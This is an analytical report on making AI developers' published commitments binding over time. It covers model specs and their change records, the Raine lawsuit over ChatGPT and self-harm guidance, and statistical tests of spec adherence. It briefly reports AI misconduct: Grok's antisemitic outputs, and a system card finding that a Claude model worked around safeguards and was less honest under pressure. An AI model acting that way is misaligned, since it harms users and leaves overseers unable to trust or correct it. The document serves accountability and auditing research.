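# Making developer commitments about AI behavior binding over time

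## What developers promise about AI behavior, and what makes a promise binding

Artificial intelligence developers, the companies that train models and offer them to users or other businesses, publish statements about how their models will behave and how the companies will conduct themselves. Different documents may cover how a chatbot should handle a politically loaded question, what happens to the conversation afterwards, and what the company will do if a new model turns out to be dangerous. Many of these statements are voluntary. The developer writes the text and runs the model, and can later change either. Users, customers and regulators have ways to hold a developer to its word, including consumer law, contracts, technical tests and outside audits, though much of the relevant law predates the technology.

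### Models, products and versions

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a set of trained parameters together with an architecture, which is the plan by which the parameters turn an input into an output. The parameters, which engineers usually call weights, are numbers, often many billions of them, that are adjusted during training. An AI system is the model plus the other parts that make it usable, such as the interface and the system prompt. The system prompt is a block of instructions that the developer, or a business building on the developer's model, gives the model before the user's first message. Users often never see it.

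People use a model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model on the developer's servers. An agent is a model with tools that let it run commands, edit files or send messages. It works through many steps without a new instruction for each.

A product name does little to identify the model that is running. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 in early 2023 and has since run on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and other models. API customers can sometimes choose a snapshot, which is a fixed, dated version. They can also use an alias, a name that the developer can point to a newer snapshot at any time. Even a fixed set of weights will behave differently under a new system prompt.

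The distinction between model and product has already caused trouble for a regulator. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data in GPT-3.5's training set, and OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that those measures applied to the service, while the data may already have been embedded in the model.

### Four kinds of statement

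A model specification, or spec, is a document in which a developer describes how it intends its model to behave. Examples include OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish specs. *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (Chan) distinguishes a spec from a system prompt because developers usually write the spec for human readers, and the model may not have access to it while answering.

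Specs mix promises with aspirations. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's commitment never to use system messages (system-prompt instructions) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That commitment is a promise about OpenAI's own conduct, but OpenAI describes most of the Model Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of what its models do. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) similarly warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the text.

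Privacy terms state what user data a developer collects and how it uses that data, including whether it trains later models on people's conversations. In September 2026, users of the programmers' forum Hacker News complained that Google's Gemini app would not run until they agreed to such training, according to The AI Downside's *‘I’ll Simply Cancel’* (2026). A blog that gathers complaints is weak evidence of what Google's terms required. Still, it is common for users to have to either accept a developer's terms or give up the product, with no chance to negotiate.

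Agent defaults determine what an agent does unless the user changes the setting, including when it asks for permission. OpenAI wants its agents to act within an agreed scope of autonomy and to pause for clarification or approval where appropriate. Chan found that the system card for GPT-5.3 Codex, the testing report OpenAI published with that coding model, did not clearly evaluate whether the model does this. Users can come to rely on a default as they would on a promise, even if the developer never promised to keep it. For example, someone who has spent six months watching an agent ask before it deletes files will stop checking whether it still asks.

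Safety frameworks are published plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, once committed the company to pause scaling its models if its safety measures fell behind, regardless of what its rivals were doing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that Version 3 removed the unilateral pause commitments. California and the European Union now attach legal duties to such frameworks.

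### The problem of time

Unlike a company that sells kettles, an AI developer keeps control of its product and can change how it behaves after customers start using it. OpenAI has said that it writes the Model Spec, sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reported this when covering a revision that October, which also adjusted some behavioral defaults.

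Either the spec or the model's behavior can change without the other. Chan warns that a developer could respond to public criticism by editing the spec and leaving the model as it was. The reverse happened at xAI in July 2025, when an unauthorized change to the system prompt, without any retraining, led its chatbot Grok to make frequent antisemitic comments.

Meanwhile, users come to depend on the model. A business writes and tests its instructions against one model's habits, a hospital or school approves a tool based on its published terms, and a person shares two years of private conversations. Each of these makes it harder to leave. The developer knows that an unhappy customer can easily go elsewhere at first, but that threat is much weaker later on. Promises therefore matter most to users when the market has become less able to enforce them.

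### Five conditions for a binding promise

A statement of this kind binds a developer over time only if five things are true:

1. The text is definite enough that two readers would agree on whether a given act breaks it.
2. Past versions survive, so that anyone can establish what the promise was on a given date.
3. Somebody outside the company can notice a breach.
4. Somebody has standing, that is, a recognized right to bring a complaint and have it decided.
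5. Breach costs the developer more than compliance.

Small edits can make a promise less definite. Google DeepMind's framework once set a threshold at AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" of research progress. Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks in *Silent Revision* and found that the later text refers only to "historical rates", so it no longer gives a number that a reader could in principle check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that xAI replaced "would" with "may" throughout much of its framework between February and August 2025. OpenAI's promise about system messages is firmer than most because it contains the word "never", but it also contains "intentionally", so a complainant would have to prove intent.

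Old versions of developers' documents can be hard to find or identify when somebody needs them. Zhu found nine cases in which developers had replaced a file with altered text at the same address or under the same version label. Only two of the nine alterations were material, but two people could still have documents with the same name and different text. Zhu had to take fourteen files from the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, and could not retrieve three known versions.

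A breach is harder to notice with a model than with most products. As Chan observes, users may not realize that a model has manipulated them. One bad answer also doesn't show whether the fault is isolated or general. The AI Downside found users complaining that models had quietly gotten worse over a few months, but none of them could prove it because developers change what they serve without notice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists as a research area techniques for verifying with high confidence that a system is what its developer claims.

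Whether someone has standing to enforce a developer's promise depends on who they are. A paying customer may have a contract, and a consumer regulator has statutory powers. Someone who only read the spec and trusted it may have neither. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that developers revise voluntary safety commitments unilaterally and that no forum exists in which they must justify their safety decisions.

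The condition about cost draws on the others, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let c be the cost of keeping the promise, p the chance that anyone notices a breach, q the chance that someone with standing then acts and wins, and L the resulting loss to the developer. In expectation, breach costs more than compliance only if

p × q × L > c.

To use invented numbers, suppose a developer would lose $10 million for breaking a promise, with a 10% chance of detection and a 20% chance of successful legal action after that. The expected loss is $200,000, so a promise that costs $1 million to keep is a bad bargain for the developer. Doubling the chance of detection would raise the expected loss as much as doubling the $10 million. Damage to reputation doesn't depend on legal action, but it still depends on detection. Competition affects the cost of keeping the promise, because rivals can undercut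 a developer that spends on safety. When one developer lowers its standards, the others face pressure to follow.

Each available mechanism supplies some of these conditions. Change records preserve old text and show where it moved. Tests of adherence make breaches visible, as do methods for detecting silent updates, which are changes that affect behavior and that the developer does not announce to users beforehand. Laws against deception, contract law, consumer rights and privacy enforcement mainly give particular people standing and impose consequences for breaches. Safety statutes can also require publication, which helps make promises definite and preserve them, and independent auditors can examine evidence that the public never sees.

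### The White House commitments

One large set of promises lacked most of these conditions. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments covered testing models by attacking them (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased weights from theft, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as climate change. They came with no penalty for failure and no mechanism for monitoring. Their scope also changed, from models more powerful than the industry's current frontier in the July 2023 text to models more powerful than the signatory's own best in the September text.

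Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to establish what the 16 companies had done to meet their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each tied to a verbatim excerpt, which gave 480 company-indicator pairs. Two of the researchers independently scored every pair, supporting each score with a source and a quotation. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments, such as "protect children", which didn't specify what would count as protecting them.

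The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple, which had signed last, scored lowest, with 13.3%. Of the eight commitments, security of model weights had the lowest average, given as 17% in the paper's headline figures and 22.9% in its results section. The figures differ because of Palantir, which the text lists among eleven companies with zero but the score chart shows with full marks. The marking of AI-generated content had the highest average, 92.2%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

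Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had themselves disclosed by December 31, 2024, so these scores are not rates of compliance. A zero means that they found insufficient public evidence, and the company may have kept its promise in private. Companies have decent reasons to say little about weight security, since a detailed description of the defenses would help a thief. Some scores were also generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents detection of some abuse. The scores also can't show whether a company acted because of its promise or would have done the same anyway.

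The study found that an outsider could confirm about half of what the companies had promised, more than a year after most of them had signed. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence. The researchers recommend that future commitments state what would count as fulfillment and require periodic public reports, which would make the text more definite and breaches easier to notice.

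### The case for flexibility

Developers have good reasons to keep the power to revise their rules for model behavior. Such rules go out of date quickly. OpenAI's spec used to advise models to show their working before answering hard calculation problems, but later models learned to do this in training, so the advice became unnecessary. New abilities, such as acting as agents, also need rules that nobody could have drafted in advance. Finally, some rules are mistaken, and a developer that could not change them would have to keep training models to follow them.

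Binding promises can also delay urgent fixes. If a law had required xAI to give thirty days' notice before any change in Grok's behavior, the company would have had to either break the law or leave the antisemitic version running for a month. Wang and colleagues, who do not defend loose promises, grant that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and apply one approach across several legal systems.

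The most serious objection to enforcement is that it could discourage developers from making clear commitments. A company that publishes nothing about its models' behavior has no published promise to break. Chan notes that pressure to demonstrate adherence could push developers to make their specs vague, or to leave out behaviors that are hard to achieve. Enforcing existing specs more strictly might therefore lead developers to publish less, or to publish weaker commitments, unless something also obliges them to publish and to be specific.

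None of this requires silent changes. OpenAI itself argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit". A developer can release an urgent fix at once and publish the notice a day later, and it can repeal a bad rule openly. Zhu's comparison of safety frameworks also shows how developers have used their freedom: 230 of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Language models did much of the coding and no second person independently checked it, so the exact share could change. Some of those commitments may have deserved to go. But learning from experience should tighten some rules as well as loosen others, so developers should explain why their changes lean so heavily toward loosening.

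## Published specifications and their change records

Outsiders can ask a developer to explain a change only if they have the old text and know when the new version replaced it. OpenAI's Model Spec is a good example because the company has published dated versions since May 2024 and keeps a public archive.

### How OpenAI publishes and archives the Model Spec

OpenAI released the first Model Spec on May 8, 2024, and the second on February 12, 2025. It dedicated the second version to the public domain and put the source text on GitHub, a site where programmers store files with their history (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). The newest version always appears at the same web address, and each dated version has its own. OpenAI describes the GitHub collection as containing the source text, a sample of test prompts and an archive of all versions released from February 2025 onward, which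 would not include the first version.

GitHub stores each revision as a commit, which is a dated copy of the files. Anyone can compare two commits in a diff, which shows the lines OpenAI added or deleted. Each commit also has a fingerprint computed from its contents and from the commit before it. If OpenAI altered an old version, that fingerprint and all the later ones would change, and anyone with an earlier copy could show that OpenAI had altered it. The public-domain dedication lets outsiders keep and republish copies without permission.

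The archive doesn't show how OpenAI reached its decisions, including who wanted a given edit or who objected. In October 2025 it held only three commits, so it showed the differences between releases but none of the drafting. OpenAI has said that any employee can propose a change, that the legal department is among those consulted, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text.

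OpenAI also announced in February 2025 that it would no longer write a blog post for every update. Some updates since then have had only a short entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, with a link to the full text. The main releases so far are these:

| Release | Main changes |
|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | First version |
| February 12, 2025 | More weight on customization and intellectual freedom; public archive begins |
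| September 12, 2025 | Top level of authority renamed "Root"; new rules for agents |
| October 27, 2025 | Self-harm guidance extended to delusions and mania; new rule against fostering isolation or emotional reliance |
| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | More guidance on relationships with teenagers and on false premises; new section on the model's capabilities and limits |
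| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values; most style guidance retired |

The five values in the latest Model Spec release are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that republishes companies' announcements, had no later Model Spec entry as of November 24, 2026.

One edit in that release shows why the short announcements are not enough. The Model Spec assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a root-level rule in conversation, but a user can explicitly override a user-level rule. In September 2025 OpenAI added a rule that agents should control the side effects of their actions, for example by preferring steps that can be undone. In its October 2026 release note, OpenAI mentioned only that it had revised this guidance, and Newsroom America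 reported that OpenAI had expanded it. Both statements were accurate, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had also moved the rule from root level to user level.

OpenAI disclosed the move in a one-line changelog entry that gave the new level. The practical effect may be small. Mowshowitz relays an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that users could already authorize most of what the new level allows. Still, a business that had approved an agent because no user could override this rule would have had to read the changelog or compare the two versions to learn that users now could.

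Labels can mislead in a similar way. OpenAI described the retired material as mostly style guidance. Mowshowitz says it included sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he thinks are about character and should have gained authority instead of being retired.

### What the disclaimers take back

OpenAI (2025) states in the October 27, 2025 version that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" and that it will continuously update the text, which its release notes call a "living document". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still using the same phrase, "do not yet fully reflect", a year later. The disclaimer includes no deadline and no figure for how large the gap may be. A user who catches a model breaking a rule has therefore found something OpenAI already said would happen.

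Some of the gap between the spec and the model's behavior is unavoidable. OpenAI explains that training can lag behind the text or accidentally teach the wrong lesson, and that no training covers every situation. When training causes a mismatch, the company treats it as a serious bug and adjusts either the model's behavior or the spec. This response is more troubling for anyone who relies on the spec. Changing the spec will sometimes be right, because the rule was a bad one. But if OpenAI can fix a breach by rewriting the rule, the rule gives users little protection unless the old wording survives.

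The disclaimers don't cover OpenAI's promises about its own conduct, such as the one about system messages and objectivity. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI committed to being open about significant further changes to model behavior in its consumer products, such as those made through system messages. It also stated that the public text, though it may leave out details, is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior". If the company were secretly training a model toward a contrary goal, that statement would be false when published, whether or not the training worked. Mowshowitz found that the October 2026 rewrite did not change the list of "red-line principles", which includes the openness commitment.

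### Claude's constitution and other specs

Anthropic has published two documents as Claude's constitution. The first, from May 2023, was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The second, from January 2026, is a long essay that explains to the model why it should behave in certain ways. In the essay, Anthropic says that parts of the text will probably look misguided in hindsight and that it intends to revise the document. It also commits to seeking feedback on it from Claude models. As with OpenAI, the firmest statements are about the company's own conduct, such as the statement that the constitution has final authority over any more specific guidelines Anthropic uses in training.

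A diff between the two documents would be nearly useless, since almost every line is new. In its announcement, Anthropic gave a general reason for the switch, which is that it thinks models apply principles better in new situations if they understand the purpose behind them. It did not go through the old principles one by one to say which it had kept.

Future revisions of Anthropic's constitution may also be hard to judge. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. When OpenAI moves a rule from one level to another, an outsider can point to the line that changed. If Anthropic softened an explanation across several paragraphs, Claude's behavior might change just as much, but critics would have no single sentence to quote.

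Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026, according to Constantin. xAI took a different approach in May 2025, when it began posting Grok's system prompts on GitHub. Editing those prompts changes the product more directly than editing a spec does, but the prompts don't describe xAI's training goals.

### The self-harm guidance, 2022 to 2025

A lawsuit over a teenager's death showed the value of old versions, because the case depended on how OpenAI's guidance about suicide and self-harm had changed.

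OpenAI's July 2022 behavior guidelines, written before ChatGPT's launch, treated content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm as inappropriate and prescribed a refusal along the lines of "I can't answer that."

Under the Model Spec of May 8, 2024, the model was instead to give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources. It "should not change or quit the conversation", and it must not encourage or enable self-harm. OpenAI placed this guidance under its rule on information hazards, which also covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on that first version, Mowshowitz proposed splitting the rule in two, because one half needed to be far more robust against workarounds than the other.

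OpenAI separated the subjects in the version of February 12, 2025, moving self-harm from the part on disallowed content to one about taking extra care in risky situations. It kept the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm, at what was then the highest level of authority.

Readers could see these edits as a retreat, because OpenAI replaced refusal, a simple rule that is easy to test, with instructions to keep a vulnerable person talking. They could also see them as an improvement, because someone who confides suicidal thoughts and receives a flat refusal gets no help. Readers can't tell from the texts alone which motive OpenAI had.

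### How the Raine family used the old versions

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In October they filed an amended complaint comparing the three texts.

The family's argument depended on when OpenAI changed its guidelines. In the 2022 version, OpenAI had considered refusal the right response. It changed this to continued engagement on May 8, 2024, five days before it unveiled GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It made a further change in February 2025, about two months before his death. According to the complaint, his use rose after that change, from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 a day in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. The family had first accused OpenAI of reckless indifference. They used the document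 history to allege intentional misconduct, a more serious charge that can support punitive damages.

The versions are good evidence of what OpenAI published and when, but weaker evidence of what caused the conversations. The rise in Adam's use fits the family's account, but it would also fit a worsening of his condition. The spec also doesn't identify which version, if any, shaped the GPT-4o he was using on a particular day. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had trained its models since early 2023 to answer such users with supportive language. If so, the behavior changed more than a year before the Model Spec described it. That would weaken the link between the 2024 edit and the harm, but it would also mean that OpenAI had dropped its refusal rule without telling the public. Internal records, which plaintiffs can demand once a case is under way, could settle the point.

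OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It said that, to the extent the death could be attributed to any cause, the cause was misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms of use barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. The company also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Each side thus relied on a document that OpenAI had written. The terms of use set requirements for customers, while the spec, by OpenAI's account, describes the company's aims.

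KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported on December 1, 2026 that families were still trying to establish in that court whether the law can hold the company responsible. Such cases also leave open whether a developer's edits to its own spec can help prove fault.

### What a change record needs

The Raine case suggests that a useful record would contain the old text and the new text, the reason for the change, the date it took effect and the models it affected. OpenAI does well on the first two and poorly on the last two, and Anthropic's record is thinner.

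| Element | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | Archive from February 2025 | The 2023 list, as a separate document |
| New text | Full text, with a changelog | Full text |
| Reason | Brief, usually by theme | General, for the whole rewrite |
| Effective date | Publication date of the text | Publication date of the text |
| Models affected | OpenAI's product models in general | General-access Claude models in general |

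A spec's publication date does not reliably show when the behavior it describes took effect. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, one of ChatGPT's models, to recognize emotional distress better. It published the related spec revision 24 days later, although it usually describes the spec as being ahead of its models.

A change may also reach customers at different times. On the day of the five-values release, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans but did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Model Spec has long discouraged flattery. Someone comparing ChatGPT with the spec that evening could have reached opposite conclusions depending on their subscription.

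OpenAI could fix most of this with little effort. It already announces model and spec updates on the same page, so each spec entry could list the models trained on the new text, and each model entry could name the spec version the model was trained on. Finding out whether a model follows that version would still require testing.

### Archives outside the company

A developer's own archive covers only what the developer chooses to keep, so others keep copies too. The Internet Archive supplied some of the missing safety frameworks in Zhu's study. Open Terms Archive records the terms of online services and publishes the changes between versions. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, tracks changes to AI companies' policies.

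In March 2025 the Midas Project noticed that several of the White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's transparency pages, and TechCrunch reported the deletion. Anthropic replied that it remained committed to the commitments and would add a section showing how its work lined up with them. The commitments may never have changed, but without the archive few people would have known to ask about them, and Anthropic might not have reaffirmed them in public.

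Outside archives are weakest on exact dates. A tracker checks a page at intervals, so it can prove only that a change happened between two checks. If a company edits the page twice in between, the middle version is lost. Releasebot lists OpenAI's spec entry as dated October 29, 2026, but first detected it on November 6. Press coverage establishes the date in that case. For a minor edit that no journalist covers, an outsider might have to rely on the company for the date. These archives also can't capture internal guidelines, or system prompts that a developer never publishes.

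### Whether old versions discourage clear specs

Developers have reason to worry about how plaintiffs will use such archives. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week that October. If a company weakens a rule before an accident, the edit looks like the cause, and if it strengthens a rule afterward, the edit looks like an admission of fault. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer vague rules or none. OpenAI is open about considering such risks, since one of its spec's three stated goals is to protect the company from legal and reputational harm.

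California law already deals with part of the problem. Its evidence code bars plaintiffs from using a precaution taken after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies won't put off repairs for fear of lawsuits. But the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the bar does not apply to strict liability, where a plaintiff has to prove that a product was defective but not that anyone was careless. The Raines brought both kinds of claims, so the rule would only partly protect OpenAI's stronger guidance of October 2025, which came after Adam's death. It does not protect the edits of May 2024 and February 2025, and it shouldn't, because it is meant to encourage repairs, not the removal of safeguards.

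Not publishing would also protect a developer less than the objection implies. OpenAI says it uses the Model Spec internally to coordinate its research, product, safety and legal teams. A company that stopped publishing would still need a similar document, and plaintiffs could still demand it in a lawsuit. Publication does hurt the developer, but only by exposing it sooner, because a family can read the text while deciding whether it has a case, before a court has ordered anything.

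OpenAI's conduct since the Raine complaint gives the objection limited support. Five days after the family amended its complaint, the company released a version with more self-harm guidance, and it has published three more updates since. Any chilling effect did not stop it from publishing, but it is harder to rule out that legal caution shaped what it published. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the October 2026 version have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do in difficult cases. Such examples also commit OpenAI to very little. Haste or a wish to leave more to the model's judgment could explain them equally well, and Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one overall.

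A legal duty to publish would weaken developers' incentive to say less, and California already requires large developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks. A narrower protection might be enough for specs. A legislature could extend the evidence rule on later repairs to strict liability claims when a developer strengthens a published rule, provided the developer keeps the old version public.

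## Measuring whether a model follows its specification

Anyone with ordinary access to a model can run a basic test of whether it follows its published spec, but auditors with deeper access can learn more. Most published tests use other AI models to grade the answers because people cannot grade thousands of them quickly or cheaply.

### From a written rule to a score

The tests follow roughly the same steps:

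1. Split the spec into statements that a single answer could obey or break.
2. Write prompts that put each statement under pressure.
3. Send the prompts to the model and save its answers.
4. Have people or other models grade each answer against the statement.
5. Report the share of answers that comply, for each statement as well as overall.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's own tests. The Model Spec requires models to follow every applicable instruction unless it conflicts with one from a higher authority. In the test, a business has set up the model as "HaikuBot" and instructed it to answer with a single haiku no matter what. A user then asks for three romantic haiku to choose from. The business has higher authority than the user, so the model passes only if it writes one haiku and nothing else.

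Most rules are harder to isolate. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted rules from eleven documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution, and used a panel of three models to discard any that no single answer could break. They found that extraction tends to drop qualifiers, so the test may hold a model to a stricter rule than the developer wrote. The panel also discarded too much, because much of a spec describes how the assistant behaves without phrasing it as a rule. In a small sample of rejected passages from the two developers' specs, a human expert would have kept 55.6%. Such errors are a particular problem for a document like Claude's constitution, which is mostly explanation.

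### SpecEval's three-way comparison

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first systematic audit of models against their developers' own specs. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They used 118 statements: 46 from OpenAI's Model Spec, 49 from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution, and 23 from the rules that Google's DeepMind published in 2022 for Sparrow, a research chatbot.

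For each statement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed scenarios, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and turned them into prompts. It then used the grades from each round to search for better prompts. The researchers kept 20 prompts per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small random sample by hand.

The main comparison tested each developer's models against that developer's own spec, with a model from the same developer as the judge. A developer can claim that an outside judge misread the spec, but it would find its own model's verdicts harder to dismiss. Anthropic's models passed 81.6% of the time, OpenAI's 75.9% and Google's 64%.

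These figures are not failure rates in ordinary use, because the researchers sampled prompts evenly across the range of grades to draw out both good and bad answers. An easier mix would have raised every score. Google's result is the least informative because, as Chan notes, it is unclear whether Sparrow's rules still apply to the company's models. Self-grading can also hide failures, since a model that misinterprets a rule may break it and then grade the result as compliant. Ahmed and colleagues checked for this by averaging the grades given by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the scores did not change much.

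Scores for single statements are more useful than an average to someone relying on a particular promise. Claude models did better than OpenAI's on OpenAI's spec overall, but they did poorly on its rule that refusals should be short and never preachy. GPT-4.1 did well on that rule and worse on avoiding political manipulation. Many users would care far more about the political manipulation result, which an average hides.

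### Later tests

Guo and Wolfe's test, which OpenAI published in March 2026, has 596 prompts on 225 clauses of the Model Spec. Each prompt comes with a short rubric that a researcher has reviewed. GPT-5 Thinking uses the spec, the conversation and the rubric to score each answer from 1 to 7. It scores each answer five times, and the answer passes if the median score is at least 6.

GPT-4o complied with OpenAI's spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Part of the rise since GPT-4o was to be expected, because OpenAI had changed the spec after training the older models. Guo and Wolfe also warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. Every prompt has the same weight, so a formatting lapse lowers a model's score as much as a lapse in handling a suicidal user.

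Rhodes and Singer, of the company Confidential Core AI, published a harsher assessment in November 2026. They wrote four prompts for each rule, ranging from a plain request to adversarial pressure, and looked separately at rules phrased as requirements, with words such as "must". GPT-4o broke 70.7% of these rules in OpenAI's spec at least once and failed 36.2% of the prompts, so the headline figure depends heavily on whether one counts rules or prompts. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the equivalent rules in Claude's constitution, and a Claude Sonnet model failed 3.4% of the prompts.

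GPT-4o was sixteen months older than the version of the spec they used, so its result is poor evidence that OpenAI broke a promise. They also tested GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that version. On a matched set of prompts, GPT-5.5 violated the firm rules 31.7% of the time, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models, which have no connection to OpenAI's document, violated the same rules 22.0% and 23.2% of the time.

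Even so, such scores are not a fair way to rank developers by how well they keep their own promises. GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on Claude's constitution than on OpenAI's spec, and so did Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with no connection to either. OpenAI's rules are harder to follow, at least as Rhodes and Singer tested them. A developer can therefore look less faithful than another just because its rules are more demanding.

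Anthropic tries to avoid giving its models credit for behavior that any well-trained model would show. *Constitutional Adherence*, an outside summary of the company's method, describes an investigator model that creates scenarios where the constitution calls for something other than a generic model's default. The scenarios draw on 40 areas of the constitution, and each transcript gets a score from −3 to +3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reports that the model scored particularly high on adherence. But newer models do not always improve. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported slightly more misaligned behavior overall than in Opus 5, and less honesty under pressure than in other recent Claude models.

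### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a model followed a rule in 98% of answers last month and an update has reduced that to 95%. With 100 answers from each version, a tester would expect two failures before and five after, and luck alone could easily produce that difference. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (two-sided significance) and to require an 80% chance of catching a real change (power). The number of answers needed from each version is then approximately

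n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two adherence rates. With 0.98 and 0.95 this gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0475) ÷ 0.0009, or about 585. The tester would then expect about 12 failures from the old version and 29 from the new one.

Smaller changes and rarer violations need much larger samples:

| Change to detect | Graded answers per version |
|---|---|
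| Adherence falls from 98% to 95% | 585 |
| Adherence falls from 98% to 97% | 3,800 |
| Violations rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| Violations rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The formula assumes the answers are independent. Twenty variations on one scenario give less information than twenty unrelated prompts. Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the tester can concentrate on those where their answers differ.

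OpenAI's 596 prompts are about enough to detect the first change in the table across the whole Model Spec. They could not show which clause the model had begun to follow less often, since each clause has fewer than three prompts on average. Testing all 225 clauses to this standard would take more than 130,000 answers per version and would produce about eleven false alarms if nothing had changed. SpecEval's 20 prompts per statement are also too few to draw a firm conclusion about any one rule, because a model that breaks a rule in 5% of answers would have a 36% chance of passing all 20.

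Rare violations matter most when a single one could do grave harm. If a model encourages self-harm in one of every 10,000 relevant conversations, a tester needs about 30,000 relevant conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Yet a service with a million relevant conversations a month would produce about 100 cases a month. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and caught the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If problems occurred at that rate, a test of 585 answers would have at most a 6% chance of including one.

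Testers are more likely to find a violation if they search for prompts that are likely to cause it. This can prove that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often users encounter it. Outsiders may also be unable to test the most serious rules. Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules, 87 of them from the two developers' specs, because testing them would have meant asking for content that usage policies prohibit.

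### When graders disagree

Sample size matters less if judges disagree on what counts as a failure. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, a project involving Anthropic and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three models to judge 5,000 answers against OpenAI's spec. Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1% of them, OpenAI's o3 in 35.5% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5%. Any two judges agreed between 67% and 77% of the time. Overall agreement among the three was 0.42, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

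The researchers traced most of these disagreements to different readings of the spec. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 rated the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it noncompliant because leaving out two well-established theories made it less factually reliable. A developer accused of breaking its rule on accuracy could defend either reading.

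A judge can also apply the wording faithfully and reach a perverse result. One statement in OpenAI's spec told models to try to prevent imminent physical harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Ahmed and colleagues found that judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR. Almost every model scored badly on this statement, and a reader who saw only the scores would think the models ignored people in danger.

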